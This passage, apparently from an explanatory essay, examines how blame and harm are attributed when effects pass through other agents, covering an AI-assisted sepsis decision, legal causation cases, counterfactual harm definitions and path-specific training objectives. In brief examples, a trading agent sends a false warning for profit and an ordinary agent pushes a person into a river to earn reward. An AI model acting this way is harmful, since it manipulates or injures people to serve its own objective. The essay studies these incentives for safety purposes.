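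This figure assumes that blame is proportional to the size of the effect, and that the clinician could foresee everything along some routes and nothing along others. In practice, a clinician who can't predict a particular recommendation may still know that the AI usually recommends something sensible for a patient who is improving.

The part that runs through the patient's state is also a problem, because the theorem measures it after both agents have responded. A clinician who could not foresee the AI's responses could not foresee this benefit either. Starting with the treatment would avoid this problem, but it could change the answer. If the agents' responses then added only 0.12 of the 0.82, as in the variation considered earlier, the clinician's share would be at least 85%.

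The estimated 82% chance that vasopressors would have worked also relies on hindsight, because it takes into account how the patient fared after step 10. The total counterfactual effect can be large for a sensible decision that turned out badly and zero for a reckless one that happened to make no difference.

The AI had recommended the treatment that the clinician accepted. If it had recommended antibiotics with vasopressors, the simulated clinician would have accepted that too, so the AI's recommendation has about the same total effect as the clinician's decision. Because the two effects overlap, the 73.5% is a reduction in the blame for one action, not one agent's share of a fixed total. The remaining 26.5% therefore doesn't automatically go to the AI.

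A more direct method would recalculate the effect using only what the clinician knew at step 10, including a rough model of the AI. This would avoid classifying each route as foreseeable or unforeseeable, but would require establishing what the clinician believed.

### Working through others on purpose

Discounting effects that pass through other agents would benefit a manipulator most, because a manipulator's whole effect may pass through them. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by discounting only responses that the agent could not be expected to predict. A manipulator predicts the response and relies on it, so the discount does not apply. The split alone does not distinguish a manipulator from someone who made an honest mistake.

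Suppose a trading agent sends a false warning, the recipient sells at a loss of 200 units, and the sender buys cheaply and gains 200. In a second case, the sender passes on the same warning from a faulty data feed and gains nothing. The recipient's entire loss passes through its own response in both cases, so the split is the same.

The cases differ if one instead splits the effect on the sender's own payoff. In the first case, the sender's gain also depends on the recipient's response, and in the second the sender gains nothing. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses causal models to define intention, and this difference matters under its definition. An agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goals, so the causal graph must contain a path from the agent's decision through the outcome to its utility. Here the outcome is the recipient's decision to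 sell.

Such a path is necessary for intention but does not prove it. The sender of an honest warning might also benefit when others act on it. Knowing who benefited narrows the list of suspects, but an investigator would still need evidence of why the sender acted, such as its other messages or what it does when the recipient's response no longer benefits the sender.

### Intervening acts and complicity

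Criminal law often treats a second person's voluntary act as breaking the chain of causation. In the best-known version of this idea, from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of responsibility for causing the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American law requires, among other things, that the second person be a responsible agent, act without coercion, bring about the harm with great culpability (usually intentionally), and not act on a motive that the first person supplied.

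These conditions concern the quality of the second agent's decision, which the split does not measure. B's deletion of the database has the same effect whether B obeyed willingly, under threat or because A had lied about what the database contained. A planner that gives an order may also have supplied the motive to obey it, in which case the actor's obedience would not break the chain of causation. If software cannot be a legally responsible agent, its acts could not break the chain either.

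A recent English murder case turned on what counts as an informed decision. Peter Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a prescribed sedative taken with whisky. A jury convicted Benjamin Field of his murder in 2019. Judges dismissed his appeal in 2021, reasoning that Farquhar's decision to drink was not informed because he did not know that the person he was drinking with intended him to die. The Court of Appeal (2026) rejected this reasoning and quashed the conviction. It held that a hidden intention did not change the act of drinking or make the decision any less free, deliberate and informed. It compared providing the whisky to supplying the drug in an earlier case, *Kennedy (No 2)*, where the House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death of the person who took the drug.

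The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. Hits Radio's *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar* reports that Field will face a new trial.

A counterfactual analysis would instead test whether Farquhar would have lived if nobody had provided the whisky. He might have, even if his decision to drink was voluntary in law. One person's act can therefore have a large effect that passes entirely through the victim's free choice, even when a court finds that the act did not cause the death.

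The law has also used a test closer to Triantafyllou and colleagues' proposal. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 2 Interactive key cases* describes a company that stored diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap. An unknown person opened the tap, and the diesel ran into a river. The House of Lords asked whether that act was normal or extraordinary, not whether it was free, deliberate and informed. It judged the act normal, so the act did not break the chain of causation. But in *Kennedy*, the House of Lords confined this approach to the pollution statute at issue.

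Someone who influences a crime through another person's free choice can still be guilty as an accomplice. Complicity exists partly because voluntary acts break the chain of causation, so convicting those who encourage or help requires another legal basis. Prosecutors generally do not have to prove that the crime would have failed without the accomplice, so an accomplice can be liable even if their total effect is zero. If the person who carries out the act is deceived about what they are doing, or is too young to be responsible, courts can instead treat them as an innocent agent and the instigator as the main offender.

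Theories of complicity disagree about why accomplices are responsible. On a causal view, accomplices are responsible because they contribute to another person's wrong. The agent-specific effect is therefore relevant, though it can miss contributions that turned out to be unnecessary. On a participation view, joining in on purpose is enough, so the size of the effect matters much less.

### When someone else would have given the order

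Suppose an adviser, A, orders B to do something harmful and B obeys. If A had stayed silent, a second adviser, C, would have given the same order. The total effect of A's silence is zero, and so is every agent-specific effect. If B is the effect agent, it must do what it would have done after A's silence, which is to obey the same order from C.

The agent-specific effect lets every agent respond in the calculation of what B would have done. This helped in the two-step sepsis case, but here it hides A's influence. A path-specific effect can reveal that influence by silencing A, keeping C silent as in the record, and letting B respond. B then receives no order, so the effect is −1.

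*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adopts a definition of actual causation that uses the same device. Roughly, an event caused an outcome if both occurred and a different event would have led to a different outcome, with some other variables held at their actual values. In one of the paper's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, but it did not in fact kill him. If we hold that fact fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. In the same way, A's order caused B's harmful act.

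Courts reach similar conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says liability falls on a cause that pre-empts another, not on the one it pre-empts, so A would be liable and C would not. If A and C gave the order at the same time and either order was enough, the law would generally hold both liable, even though neither made a difference alone. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, the two orders together are the cause, and each is part of it.

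Holding other agents' actions fixed can also count too many actions as causes. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a soldier drowning in a river while an officer decides whether to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier. The officer's decision therefore counts as a cause of death, even though the soldier would have died either way.

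| | Second adviser | Drowning soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the alternative on the harm | 0 | 0 |
| Every agent-specific effect | 0 | 0 |
| Effect with one other agent's action held fixed | −1 (C stays silent) | −1 (first sharpshooter does not fire) |
| Intuitive verdict | A caused the harm | The officer did no harm |

No rule based on these numbers alone can give the intuitive verdict in both cases. One relevant difference is that A started the events that led to the harm, whereas the officer failed to prevent a harm.

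Richens and colleagues make the same point with two stories that share a causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death and Alice can't stop her. In both stories, Alice leaves Bob worse off if Eve's inaction is held fixed, but better off if Eve is free to respond. Richens and colleagues hold Eve's inaction fixed when they judge the theft, but let Eve respond when they judge the shooting, because Alice shot Bob only to prevent Eve's action.

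They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to attribute harm to someone who caused it directly than to someone who caused it as a side effect. That finding fits the verdict on the thief but does not show how people divide blame along a chain of agents. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no principle for choosing paths, so an analyst can choose whichever gives the desired answer. This is a fair objection to using path-specific effects as evidence of blame, but it is less serious if the analyst states the question before choosing a path, such as whether A's order would have mattered if C had kept out of it.

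As in the tank example, the split can reveal parts that cancel. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve notices and gives him the same amount, though she would have given him nothing without the theft. The split therefore reveals a theft that someone else compensated for, but it misses an order that someone else would have given.

### Harm compared with what?

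Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action. Let y be the actual outcome, U the affected person's utility, and Y_d the outcome under the default. Given what happened, the harm is

h = E[max(0, U(Y_d) − U(y))].

The maximum counts only the cases in which the default would have been better. A similar formula counts the benefits, and the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the action's average utility minus the default's.

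Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the first does no harm, but the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without it.

In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest measuring the harm an action causes through a chosen set of agents, but do not develop the idea. One could replace Y_d with the outcome in the third world, where only those agents respond. The resulting harms would not generally satisfy the theorem, because taking the maximum discards the negative differences that allow the parts to add up.

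In the sepsis case, the harm is 0.82 if vasopressors are the default, and 0 if the default is to accept the AI's recommendation, as the clinician did. The harm also depends on the choice of baseline when an adviser could have done several other things. Suppose an operator always opens a dangerous valve when told to, opens it 60% of the time when left alone, and never opens it when warned. An adviser told the operator to open it, causing 1 unit of damage. Silence would have reduced the expected damage by 0.4, and a warning by 1. In both comparisons the whole effect runs through the operator's response, so reporting that "100% of the effect ran through the operator" would not show which baseline was used.

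Richens and colleagues do not give a general rule for choosing the default, and their examples rely on duties and expectations. A bystander who does not treat a patient has done no harm, because not treating is the default for someone with no duty of care. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment, the default is to treat. The valve example should therefore use 1 if the adviser has a duty to warn and 0.4 if the adviser has no duty to speak.

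One natural baseline for an AI adviser is the human expert working alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that offer an expert a set of likely answers. A system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gives a wrong answer with its help. The aim is to find settings that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses. This baseline is useful for deciding whether to introduce an adviser, but it would not show that an adviser could easily have given better advice.

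Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative event would have caused a better outcome. As with actual causation, the comparison may hold other variables fixed. They argue that a default action gives the wrong answer when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that someone asking whether the drug harmed the patient wants a comparison with no treatment.

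A single default level of utility causes difficulties when several agents are involved. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob a golf club, and Eve then robs him. Eve would not have dared to rob him if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility must be higher than his utility after being robbed. But then Alice also harmed him, since he would have been better off with the club. Default actions are better suited to identifying which of several agents did harm, because Alice's default can be to keep her club and Eve's can be not to rob anyone.

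The list of available alternatives also matters. In Beckers and colleagues' main example, an autonomous car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse collision. They call this harm but not strict harm if the only alternative was to do nothing, because that would have injured him more. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If he is right, adding this option makes the swerve strictly harmful. The manufacturer and Bob could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether to include an alternative that depends on how Bob would have responded.

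### Training an agent to ignore a channel

Path-specific effects can also shape an agent's behaviour before any harm occurs. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call some parts of the environment delicate, such as people's political beliefs or preferences. Specifying what these should be is hard, and deliberately influencing them can easily do damage. Their method trains an agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate parts.

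To score an action, the designer first estimates how the delicate part would have developed under a default action or policy. The designer then calculates the reward the agent would get from the action being scored if the delicate part followed that default course. Changing the delicate part can no longer improve the agent's score, so the agent has no incentive to change it. A natural direct effect is constructed the same way, with the delicate part as the mediator.

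In one test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every action as if the person were still blocking the short route, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short route.

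When one agent directs another, the designer must choose carefully what to protect. If the designer protected the actor's whole response, every order would earn the planner the same reward, because its orders affect the world only through that response. The planner would then have no reason to give good orders. The designer could instead protect only the actor's preferences, for example, and let the planner benefit when the actor uses accurate information. The model would then have to represent preferences and information separately.

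This score also has the identification problem described earlier, so designers need further assumptions or a simulator when there is more than one time step. Farquhar and colleagues offer simpler substitutes, such as freezing the delicate part at its current value, which still removes the incentive even if it estimates the effect inaccurately.

An agent trained with path-specific objectives can still have a large effect through other people's responses, even though it gained nothing in training from changing their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simulated recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but preferences still drifted, and they drifted to some extent even when the recommendations were random.
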